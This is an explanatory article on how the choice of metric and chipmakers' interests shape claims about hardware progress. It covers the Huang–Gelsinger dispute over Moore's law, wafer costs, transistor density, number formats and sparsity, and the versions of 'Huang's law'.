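# How the choice of metric and the interests of chip firms shape claims about hardware progress

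## What does it mean to say that a hardware trend continues?

A hardware trend is a rate of improvement in computer hardware that stays roughly steady for years. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) that this pace had held from the 1960s to the 2010s but was slowing. The heads of Nvidia and Intel have disagreed about whether the law is dead. The two sides in such a dispute are often measuring different things.

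The answer matters for AI because forecasters use the rate of hardware improvement to estimate how much computation developers will be able to afford in a given year. It also matters for law, because governments have written duties and export limits in units of computation, and those numbers stay the same while chips get faster.

### Transistors, chips and accelerators

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip is a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that carries many transistors and the wiring that joins them into circuits. Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon typically 300 mm across. As Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made*, the factory processes each wafer as a whole. It shines light through a kind of stencil onto a light-sensitive coating, etches away the exposed pattern with chemicals, and repeats this layer after layer, forming trillions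 of transistors together. A machine then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Dies that pass their tests go into protective packages with connectors, sometimes several to a package. The cost of a working transistor therefore depends on the price of processing a wafer, the number of transistors that fit on it, and the share of dies without defects.

An AI accelerator is a chip, or a package of several, that specialises in the arithmetic of AI models. It does many identical calculations side by side, which is most of what training or running a model requires, whereas an ordinary processor is built for varied tasks. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 mm², according to Nvidia's white paper on the chip, which works out to a density of about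 98 million transistors per square millimetre. Two generations later, the Rubin of 2026 has 336 billion transistors on two dies, according to *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* in Tom's Hardware.

### Operations and number formats

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures total computation, and FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Vendors usually write the speed as "FLOPS", with a prefix such as tera (10^12), peta (10^15) or exa (10^18).

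Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that a GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third in a single clock cycle, which by convention counts as two operations. Each of Nvidia's first Tensor Cores, circuits for multiplying whole grids of numbers, did 64 of these combined steps per cycle, or 128 FLOP. The speeds on a specification sheet are peaks, and AI training reaches somewhere between 20% and 70% of peak speed in practice, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

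Speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign, some for the exponent, and the rest for the significant digits. The exponent sets how large or small the number can be. The 32-bit format FP32 is accurate to about seven significant decimal digits, while the four-bit format FP4 can represent at most sixteen values.

Fewer bits allow more operations per second for two reasons. The first is that the circuits are smaller. A multiplier combines every binary digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. FP32 numbers have 24 binary digits, which makes 576 combinations, and FP16 numbers have 11, which makes 121. More of the smaller multipliers fit on the same die. In *The AetherFloat Family* (2026), a multiply-and-add circuit with a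 3 × 3 bit multiplier takes up 33% less area than one with a 4 × 4 bit multiplier, though the two designs also differ in other ways. Digit bits add more area and energy use than exponent bits, which set a number's range. In the circuits that *MIAO* (2026) covers, removing two digit bits from the unit that adds up results saved 12.7% of the area and 13.9% of the energy, while removing three exponent bits saved 2.6% and 0.9%.

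The other reason is that shorter numbers are quicker to move. Numbers half as long take up half the memory, and twice as many can travel through the same wires each second. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Shorter numbers are also less precise, which many AI models can tolerate but many scientific simulations cannot.

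Nvidia can also raise the advertised figure by assuming that the chip skips zeros. If at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, the chip can skip them, which doubles its nominal speed. Specification sheets call this the sparse speed, and they call the speed at which the chip processes every number the dense speed. The difference is easy to miss. Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s in FP16 with an asterisk. A hardware page at the University of Tübingen, which runs H100s, explains that the starred values assume sparsity and are half as high without it.

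### Who makes what

Nvidia and AMD are "fabless" firms, meaning they design chips but have no chip factories ("fabs") of their own. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures their chips, and Epoch AI finds that nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from TSMC. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips, and MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip* calls such firms integrated device manufacturers. ASML, in the Netherlands, sells equipment to chip factories and is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor in the package. This memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip.

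Google and Amazon are cloud companies, which rent out computing, but they also design AI chips. Google designs the TPU, which it uses mainly in its own data centres, and Amazon designs Trainium. Nvidia remains by far the largest designer, with about half of all AI chips shipped by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

ASML sells machines that print smaller features and TSMC sells processed wafers, so transistors per square millimetre describes their work fairly directly. Nvidia sells finished accelerators and, increasingly, whole racks of them. An accelerator's speed depends on transistor density, but also on its circuit design, its number format and the number of dies in its package.

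### Growth rates and doubling times

People state hardware trends either as growth per year or as a doubling time, and the two are easy to convert. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
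| 30% | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
| 138% | 0.8 years | about 5,800-fold |

The last column shows why a seemingly small disagreement over rates matters. After a decade, growth of 49% a year leads to a level almost four times as high as growth of 30% a year.

A fall in cost has to be converted into a rise in performance per dollar before its doubling time can be calculated. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the fall in the cost of AI hardware performance at 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much performance after a year. Performance per dollar therefore grows 43% a year and doubles in 1.9 years, whereas at 30% growth it would take 2.6 years.

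A trend continues, in the strict sense, when the growth rate g stays the same. If chips improve by 40% a year and then by 20%, they are still getting better, but the trend has slowed because the doubling time has risen from 2.1 years to 3.8. Loose claims about hardware progress often confuse "hardware is still improving" with "hardware is still improving at the old rate".

### The parts of a hardware claim

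A claim about a hardware trend is hard to interpret unless it specifies six things: what is counted, what the count is divided by, the unit of hardware, the number format or task, the set of products and the period. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) labels its metric carefully. It divides operations per second by the price of the GPU in 2024 dollars, fixes the format at FP32, and warns that newer GPUs often support faster but less precise formats. Few claims in keynote speeches or press releases are this detailed.

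Someone who says that a hardware trend continues may be counting transistors, operations, or tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce. The choice can greatly affect the growth rate, even for the same machines over the same year. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times. The higher figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication.

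A hardware trend may be measured per unit of area, per dollar, per watt or as a total. Epoch AI gives the launch price of Nvidia's leading AI chip as $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Computation per dollar also depends on whether the dollars cover the chip's list price, the cost of its components or the whole data centre around it. Epoch AI's estimates of component costs, for instance, leave out networking, cooling, buildings and land.

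A trend also depends on which unit of hardware is measured. Nvidia's specifications for the Rubin generation give an FP4 speed of 50 petaFLOP/s for one GPU, 100 for a "superchip" with two GPUs, 3,600 for a rack and about 2 million for a 100-megawatt site. The definition of "one GPU" can vary too, because a Rubin GPU is a package with two large dies. The rack holds 72 packages and 144 dies. TechSpot covered it under the name NVL144, with the same 3,600 petaFLOP/s that Nvidia now lists for the NVL72. Dividing the rack's speed by the number in its name therefore makes each GPU appear twice as fast under the new name as under the old one.

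Comparing Nvidia's figures for the H100 with its figures for Rubin is enough to show the effect of the number format. All speeds here are dense, in teraFLOP/s per GPU.

| Number format | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 33 | 1.0 |
| FP32 | 67 | 130 | 1.9 |
| FP16 | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 |
| FP4 | none listed | 35,000 | – |

On this measure, chips have become no faster in four years for climate simulations in FP64, but almost 18 times faster if we compare each chip's fastest format, FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on Rubin. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to "Huang's law", a rule of thumb about fast GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, because it mixes formats in this way. Comparisons can also mix sparse and dense speeds. Tom's Hardware gave Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s as five times the speed of the previous generation, Blackwell,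 and its 35 petaFLOP/s as three and a half times. Both ratios imply 10 petaFLOP/s for Blackwell, but Nvidia labels the 50 as sparse and the 35 as dense, so one of the comparisons must set a sparse speed against a dense one.

The choice of products affects the trend because the best chip of each year, the average chip on the market and the chip that most customers buy can improve at different rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that prices and power consumption grew almost twice as fast among Nvidia's top GPUs as across its whole data-centre range. To reflect what customers buy, Epoch AI weights chips by sales. For each quarter, it multiplies each chip's performance by the number sold, adds the results, and divides by total spending on those chips. A new chip therefore affects the figure only as it sells, whereas a record-setting chip changes a chart of the best chips as soon as it launches.

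The period covered is the easiest part of a trend claim to choose to one's advantage. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. A chart that starts before the surge shows faster average growth than one that starts after it, even though both use accurate numbers.

Two invented chips show how the choice of number format can change the measured trend. Chip A, released in 2024, reaches 1,000 teraFLOP/s in FP16 and 2,000 in FP8, its smallest format. Chip B, released in 2026, reaches 1,600 in FP16, 3,200 in FP8 and 6,400 in FP4. Suppose that until 2024 speeds had doubled every two years, both in FP16 and in the smallest format available. An analyst who compares the chips in FP16 finds that chip B is 1.6 times as fast as chip A. That is growth of 26% a year, or a doubling time of 2.9 years,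 so she concludes that progress is slowing. Her colleague compares the smallest format of each chip and finds a factor of 3.2. That is growth of 79% a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years, which suggests that progress is accelerating. Both calculations are correct, but the first is more useful to a customer whose software needs FP16, and the second to one whose model works as well in FP4 as it did in FP8.

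## Is Moore's law dead?

In September 2022 the chief executives of Nvidia and Intel disagreed about whether Moore's law was dead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had just launched the RTX 4090, an expensive graphics card for gamers. When reporters asked about the price, he told them Moore's law was dead, according to Windows Central's *Nvidia CEO declares Moore's Law dead following high-priced RTX 4090 launch*. He described the law as twice the performance at the same cost, or the same performance at half the cost, every year and a half, and said that was "completely over". He added that wafers had become much more expensive and that the idea that a chip gets cheaper over time was now "a story of the past".

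In another answer, reported in HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Declares Moore's Law Dead And Details GeForce RTX 40 Series* (2022), Huang described Moore's law as a curve of transistor density against cost. He said the curve "turned down" at around the 7 nm generation of manufacturing. According to him, moving Nvidia's graphics chips from a Samsung process to a newer one at TSMC had brought a gain of about 15%, on a measure he did not name, and had raised costs by more than that.

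Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, told a developer conference the same month that Moore's law was "alive and well". *2022 Intel Innovation Live Blog* (Schultz, 2022) reports that he also said new packaging would let designers put more transistors in each device. He had already called Moore's law "alive and well" in August, at the engineering conference Hot Chips. The slide from Gelsinger (2022) plots transistors per package, from 100 billion in 2022 to a hoped-for 1 trillion in 2030. Intel (2022) set the same goal in a December press release about keeping Moore's law on track. Digital Trends' *Intel goes to war with Nvidia and Qualcomm* (2024) reports that Gelsinger repeated his claim at the 2024 Computex trade fair, this time with a dig at Huang by name.

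So Huang was talking about performance per dollar and Gelsinger about transistors per package, whatever the package costs. If a firm sells a package with twice the transistors for twice the price, Gelsinger's version of the law can hold while Huang's fails. Each version suited the man who used it, since Huang was defending a price and Gelsinger was looking for customers for Intel's factories. Mark Papermaster, the chief technology officer of AMD, took a position between them that December. He expected transistors to keep improving for another six to eight years, "but they're more expensive" (TechPowerUp, *AMD Still Believes in Moore's Law, Unlike NVIDIA*, 2022).

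Even Gelsinger's target, a rise from 100 billion transistors to 1 trillion in the eight years to 2030, is slower than the usual two-year doubling. It implies a doubling every 2.4 years, whereas doubling every two years would reach 1.6 trillion. Sims reports in *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead* that Gelsinger later conceded in a talk at MIT that doubling had recently taken closer to three years.

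### What Moore wrote in 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his first forecast. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), he counted the components, including resistors and diodes as well as transistors, on the kind of chip with the lowest manufacturing cost per component.

There is such a chip because two effects pull against each other. A simple chip costs about the same to make and package however many components it carries, so each extra component lowers the average cost. But a chip with more components is also more likely to contain a defect, and the factory has to throw the defective chips away. A toy model makes this clearer. Suppose that each chip costs K to make and that the share of chips that work is e^(−n/m), where n is the number of components and m is a number that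 rises as the factory gets cleaner. The cost per component on a working chip is then

c(n) = K e^(n/m) / n

This cost is lowest at n = m, where it equals about 2.72K/m. With m = 50, a component costs 0.12K on a chip with 10 components, 0.05K on a chip with 50 and 0.27K on a chip with 200. If the factory improves until m = 100, the cheapest design has 100 components, and each component costs half as much as before. Chip History's *Moore's Law 101* draws the same conclusion from the 1965 article, that doubling the number of components should roughly halve the cost of each one.

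In his original 1965 article, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on circuits with 50 components, and observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years, which means halving about every year and a half. Huang's "year and a half" matches that rate, though Moore applied it to the cost of a component and Huang to the cost of performance.

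Gelsinger can appeal to the same article. His slides at Hot Chips quoted a sentence near the end, where Moore wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller functions in separate packages. But Moore was suggesting a way to save money, and he still judged the result by its total cost.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the growth had come from. Doubling every year from 1959 to 1975 would have increased complexity about 65,000-fold. The largest chips had become about 20 times bigger, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold, for a combined factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface on the gaps and wiring between components. He thought that cleverness could contribute at most another factor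 of four. After that, growth would have to come from bigger chips and finer lines alone, which had together produced the equivalent of a doubling every 1.7 years over the sixteen years. Moore now forecast that complexity would double about every two years by the end of the decade.

### How the definition moved

Moore also changed what he was counting. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critical history from 2002, Tuomi points out that Moore followed the chips with the cheapest components in 1965 and the most complex chips on the market in 1975. Tuomi also doubts the evidence. Moore's data point for 1975 was a 16,384-bit memory chip that Intel stopped making after a few months, and by his arithmetic, the chip should have had about 64,000 components.

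Mollick (2006) found another kind of selection in *Establishing Moore's Law*. Moore's graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he left out those that fell well short of what factories could make. In 1977 Robert Noyce, the other founder of Intel, published the graph in *Science* with a caption that no longer limited it to "complex" circuits, so readers could easily take it for an unbroken trend in chips generally. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each replacing the one before as the industry changed.

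Moore attributed the popular version, a doubling every 18 months, to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, House had forecast computer performance by combining the two-year doubling of components with the rising speed of each transistor. (Progress in speed slowed after about 2006, when shrinking a transistor no longer cut its power use in proportion.) By 2002, Tuomi found, people were applying the 18 months to transistor counts, the processing power of chips, the power of whole computers and the price of computing. Huang's version also concerns the price of computing. Gelsinger's is closer to Moore's 1975 version, which also followed the most complex products, but Gelsinger counts transistors per package instead of per chip.

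Tuomi calculates that, over forty years, a one-year doubling time gives about 100 million times as many transistors as a three-year doubling time.

The choice of product also affects the result. Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a fairly regular doubling every 26 months. Tuomi counted transistors on Intel's processors. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and only every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The count then grew quickly again, largely because Intel was putting more memory on the same die as the processor. One Celeron processor of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a new version a couple of months later had 19 million because Intel had added memory to it.

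Tuomi's conclusion that the law "never was valid" seems too strong, since the memory chips Mollick studied followed a steady trend for almost two decades. But both histories show that a writer who picks the product and the wording after seeing the data can nearly always find a version of Moore's law that holds.

### Transistors per chip and per package

Gelsinger's version has held up well so far, and some of the best evidence comes from Nvidia. Its Rubin package of 2026 has 4.2 times as many transistors as its H100 of 2022, a doubling every 1.9 years. Steady growth toward Gelsinger's target would put about 316 billion transistors in a package in 2026. Rubin has 336 billion, so it is slightly ahead of Intel's schedule.

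Transistor counts grew much more slowly between the same two products when measured per die. Each of Rubin's two dies has 2.1 times as many transistors as the H100's single die, which is a doubling every 3.7 years. Designers can no longer make up the difference with a bigger die, because today's lithography machines print at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) in one exposure, and the H100's die already takes up 95% of that. In Moore's 1975 breakdown, chip area alone had contributed a factor of 20, but a firm that wants that kind of growth now has to put more dies in the package.

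Two dies use about twice as much of a wafer as one, so this approach does little to make a transistor cheaper. Gelsinger himself said at Hot Chips that smaller, cheaper transistors would not be enough to sustain Moore's law, according to Electronic Design's *Plotting Out a Path to the Trillion Transistor Era* (2022). His version of the law can hold for as long as engineers can connect and cool more dies and customers will pay for them.

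### Node names and transistor density

Density is growing far more slowly, though the names of the manufacturing generations, or process nodes, suggest otherwise. TSMC sells its recent nodes as 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, or N5, N3 and N2. Node names have not matched the size of a transistor's main features for about two decades. The Chip Letter cites an industry roadmap in which a "5 nm" chip has a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm. A gate switches a transistor on and off, and the pitch is the distance from one gate or metal wire to the next.

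If the process names were lengths, the step from 3 nm to 2 nm would shrink a transistor to (2/3)², or 44%, of its area and make chips 2.25 times as dense. The actual gain is about 15%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. For the step from 5 nm to 3 nm, the names imply a factor of 2.8, but SemiAnalysis puts the gain at about 56% for one layout of TSMC's logic circuits. The two gains may cover different mixes of circuits, so they are not strictly comparable, but neither is close to a doubling.

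The steps also take longer than two years. Apple's first phones with 3 nm chips came out in 2023, and Tom's Hardware expected Apple products with 2 nm chips in 2026. If density grew by 15% every three years, it would take about fifteen years to double.

Any single density figure depends on which circuits go into it. Designers assemble a chip from standard blocks called cells, and some cells pack transistors more tightly than others. In 2017 Intel proposed that manufacturers report a weighted average of two common ones:

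density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop / its area)

A NAND gate is a simple logic circuit, here with two inputs and four transistors. A flip-flop is a larger circuit that holds one bit until the next tick of the chip's clock. The weights stand for a typical mix of simple and complicated logic, but real chips have different mixes, which can change which process ranks higher. Suppose process A fits 150 million transistors per mm² in NAND gates and 90 million in flip-flops, while process B fits 130 million and 125 million. Intel's weights give 126 million for A and 128 million for B. With weights of 0.8 for NAND gates and 0.2 for flip-flops, A leads by 138 million to 129 million.

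### Memory cells

Intel's formula leaves out SRAM, the fast on-die memory that takes up much of the area of many processors. SRAM usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. According to SemiAnalysis, the SRAM cell in N3E, a version of TSMC's 3 nm process with looser dimensions, is the same size as in the 5 nm process. This generation of manufacturing therefore increased the density of logic but not of memory cells.

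The effect on a complete chip can be large. Suppose that logic and memory each fill half of a 5 nm die. If the logic becomes 56% denser and the memory doesn't change, the logic shrinks to 64% of its old area and the whole die to 82%. The die's density therefore rises by 22% instead of 56%. A chip with a larger share of memory gains even less. Memory, which had made Intel's transistor counts grow faster around 1998, limited density gains at 3 nm.

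### Cost per transistor

Moore's 1965 forecast depended on cost, and so did Huang's complaint. The cost of a working transistor is

cost per transistor = wafer price / (density × usable area × yield)

The usable area is the part of the wafer that complete dies cover, and the yield is the share of those dies that work. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Suppose dies cover 63,600 mm² of it, 80% of them work, and each square millimetre holds 100 million transistors. The wafer then has about 5.1 trillion working transistors. At a wafer price of $20,000, a billion of them cost $3.93.

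If the wafer price rises by 50% and the density by 15%, a billion transistors cost $5.13, or 30% more. The usable area and the yield cancel out, so the cost ratio is 1.50/1.15 = 1.30. In practice, a new process often starts with a lower yield than the old one, which makes the increase larger.

These are close to the figures that some outlets reported for TSMC's 2 nm process. EE Times' *TSMC Price Hikes End the Era of Cheap Transistors* (2025) put a 2 nm wafer at $30,000 or more and a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000, and predicted that the cost per transistor would rise in a major node transition for the first time. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, gave an even larger increase of 66%. But a week after the EE Times article came TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025), which cited a report that 3 nm wafers were already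 selling for $25,000 to $27,000. The estimates agree fairly well on the price of the new wafer and disagree about the old one. With a density gain of 15%, they have very different implications:

| Report | 3 nm wafer | 2 nm wafer | Rise in wafer price | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims | about $18,000 | $30,000 | 66% | +44% |
| EE Times | about $20,000 | $30,000 | 50% | +30% |
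| TrendForce, lower 3 nm price | $25,000 | $30,000 | 20% | +4% |
| TrendForce, higher 3 nm price | $27,000 | $30,000 | 11% | −3% |

TSMC does not comment on its prices, so all of these figures are second-hand. The smaller increase seems more likely. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) gave the same range as TrendForce, and Dong, in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, still put the difference at 10–20% in the summer of 2026. However, these reports may share a source.

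The step from 5 nm to 3 nm was a little better for customers. SemiAnalysis estimated that wafers cost about 35% more and carried about 56% more transistors, which is roughly 16% more transistors per dollar. SemiAnalysis called this the weakest improvement for a major process in over fifty years, but it still counts against Huang's claim that the curve had turned down by 7 nm. The density of the half-memory die rises by only 22%, however, so the same increase in wafer price makes its transistors 11% more expensive. Huang's claim could therefore be right for many complete chips even if SemiAnalysis is right about logic.

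Comparing one node with the next can also hide price increases over time. Buyers used to expect a process to get cheaper as it aged, but TSMC has been raising prices on its older processes too. In June 2026, Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported increases of roughly 5–10% on 7 nm and newer nodes. Dong reports increases of up to 15% for some 3 nm production. If the price of a 3 nm wafer rises by 15% and a 2 nm wafer stays at $30,000, transistors at 2 nm are 9–16% cheaper than at 3 nm, even though no customer pays less than before.

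*TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise the price of its advanced nodes again in 2027, by 5–10%, and to charge a further 10–15% to customers who want more capacity than they originally ordered. By November the expected rise was as high as 20%, according to the title of TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). Even an increase of 5–10% would bring a 2 nm wafer to between $31,500 and $33,000. Its transistors would then cost 1–15% more than those on a 3 nm wafer at TrendForce's 2025 prices. *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* (Shilov) reports rumours of $45,000 a wafer for A16, the process after 2 nm. At that price, A16 would need to fit 50% more transistors on a wafer than 2 nm to keep the cost per transistor the same.

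Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, had championed Moore's law for more than forty years before he declared it dead in October 2025. *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025) argues that the law was always about lower prices creating new demand. He thinks it has ended because the cost per area of wafer now rises faster than transistor density, as manufacturing gets more complex. He expects chipmakers to keep shrinking transistors, but to make chips more valuable rather than cheaper.

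The wafer prices from EE Times and Sims clearly support him, but on TrendForce's figures price and density have risen by about the same amount, so the cost per transistor has hardly changed. It is also unclear how much of the price increase comes from complexity. Factories have certainly become more expensive. Gelsinger said at MIT that the cost of a new one had risen from about $10 billion to $20 billion in seven or eight years. But Culpium reports that TSMC's managers, after watching memory makers raise their prices, told sales staff to find ways to charge more, and Dong names scarce capacity as the immediate cause of the 2026 increases. Some of the increase may therefore be profit, which could shrink if demand for AI chips weakened or a competitor caught up.

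That would not bring back the old rate. If the cost of a transistor still halved every two years, it would have fallen by 65% in the three years between 3 nm and 2 nm. The most favourable comparison above gives a fall of 16%, which depends on a price rise for the older process. Moore's 1965 forecast rested on components getting rapidly cheaper as chips became more complex, and in that sense Huang was right that the law is dead.

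## How fast are AI chips gaining speed, and why do the estimates differ?

Transistors have not become much cheaper in recent years, but AI chips have kept getting much faster. Estimates of the rate differ widely. Rahman (2024) of Epoch AI found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62% a year for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and they calculate that a comparison Jensen Huang presented in 2024 implies 138%. Over ten years, these rates would make chips about 22, 125 and 5,800 times as fast. All three estimates rest on published specifications, so they differ because they compare different chips, circuits and number formats.

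### Where the speed comes from

The peak speed of a chip is a simple product:

peak FLOP/s = 2 × multiply-adds per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has 640 Tensor Cores that each do 64 multiply-adds per cycle, and it runs at up to 1.53 billion cycles a second. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, which gives 125 teraFLOP/s. Clock speeds have risen only modestly since then, so a faster chip mostly has to do more multiply-adds per cycle.

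One way to do that is to use more transistors, which allow more calculating units. The number of units in a product also depends on how many the vendor switches on. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the H100's full die design has 18,432 FP32 cores, but the H100s on sale have 16,896 or 14,592. The spare cores let Nvidia sell dies with a few defects.

A second way is to add matrix units such as Tensor Cores. An ordinary core needs a new instruction for each multiply-add, and the chip has to fetch the instruction, decode it and collect the numbers before calculating. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, estimates in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) that on an older manufacturing process this preparation uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single FP16 multiply-add. A matrix instruction has about the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules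 for arithmetic.

A matrix unit also reuses its inputs. Multiplying one 4 × 4 grid of numbers by another takes 64 multiply-adds, four for each of the 16 results. The two grids contain only 32 numbers, so the unit fetches each number once and uses it four times. Nvidia's P100 of 2016, which had no matrix units, reached 21.2 teraFLOP/s in FP16. The V100, which had them, reached 5.9 times that a year later.

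Shorter number formats are a third source of speed. According to Dally, an FP32 multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and an FP16 multiplier 1,640. The ratio is 4.7, close to the 4.8 that the number of digit combinations suggests. An 8-bit integer multiplier takes up only 282 square micrometres. Yet halving the number of bits usually only doubles a chip's speed, presumably because multipliers are only part of the chip and the data still has to reach them.

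Sparsity, which Nvidia introduced with the A100 in 2020, doubles a chip's theoretical speed again if a developer sets half of a model's weights to zero in the required pattern. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Merritt describes this as a simplification that doesn't compromise the model's accuracy. But Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the gain depends on the data, and report trends with and without sparsity.

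Finally, a vendor can sell several dies as one chip, as Nvidia did with the B200 in 2024. Some of its boards in the 2010s, such as the K80, also had two dies, but the connection between them was fairly slow. The B200's dies exchange data at 10 terabytes a second, fast enough for software to treat them as a single GPU. This helps customers, although it doesn't make either die faster.

### Huang's law

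Huang first spoke of a "new law" at Nvidia's annual conference in 2018. According to The Chip Letter, he said Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times as fast at simulating molecules in five years, compared with ten times under Moore's law. *IEEE Spectrum* called this Huang's law. In 2020 a *Wall Street Journal* columnist recast it as a claim that the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years. He also cited Dally's figure of a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020.

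Huang's law therefore had several versions within two years, much like Moore's. A 25-fold gain in five years works out to 90% a year, a 317-fold gain in seven and a half years to 116%, and a doubling every two years to 41%. The 62% from Del Sozzo and colleagues is well above the weakest version, and Rahman's 36% is slightly below it.

By 2023 Dally had raised his figure to a 1,000-fold gain in ten years. His chart starts with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. The axis is labelled as 8-bit integer operations, but the K20X figure is for FP32, the P100's is for FP16 and the H100's assumes sparsity. Dally was open about this, and he broke the gain down by source. The gains from each source multiply, so the fairest way to compare them is by the number of doublings each contributed.

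| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 4.0 |
| Complex instructions, including matrix instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.0 |

In Dally's breakdown, better manufacturing little more than doubled chip speed in a decade. That probably understates the chips' general improvement. In FP32, without matrix units or sparsity, the H100 reaches 67 teraFLOP/s, 17 times the speed of the K20X. Shorter formats, matrix units and sparsity then account for the remaining factor of 60, compared with the factor of 400 that Dally attributes to them.

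The two splits differ partly because the factor of 17 also includes bigger dies, higher power and better circuit design. They probably also differ because Dally measured the value of shorter formats by circuit size. He gives a factor of 16 for going from 32 bits to 8, which is the square of the fourfold reduction in length. But a smaller multiplier makes a chip faster only if the designer fills the freed space with more multipliers, which also need transistors, so there is more than one way to divide the credit. On the FP32 comparison, general improvement supplied about four of the ten doublings, and the three special techniques supplied six.

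### The 2024 version, step by step

At the 2024 Computex trade fair, Huang claimed a 1,000-fold gain over eight years. He compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 teraFLOP/s in FP16, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 teraFLOP/s in sparse FP4. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Blackwell can train GPT-4 in 10 days* (2024) noted that much of the gain came from reduced precision.

| What the comparison covers | B200 speed ÷ P100 speed | Growth per year |
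|---|---|---|
| Sparse FP4 against FP16, as presented | 1,053 | 138% |
| Dense FP4 against FP16 | 526 | 119% |
| Dense FP16 on both | 132 | 84% |
| Dense FP16, per die | 66 | 69% |

The third row assumes that FP16 runs at a quarter of the FP4 speed, or 2,500 teraFLOP/s. The gain is slightly smaller with the chips' specifications. Del Sozzo and colleagues list 2,250 teraFLOP/s for dense FP16 on the B200, and Dally gives 21.2 for the P100. Huang's comparison probably uses other versions of the same products, since Nvidia also sold a slower P100 on a plug-in card and puts a faster B200 in its own racks. With the figures from Del Sozzo and Dally, the gain in dense FP16 is 106-fold, or 53-fold per die, which is 64% a year.

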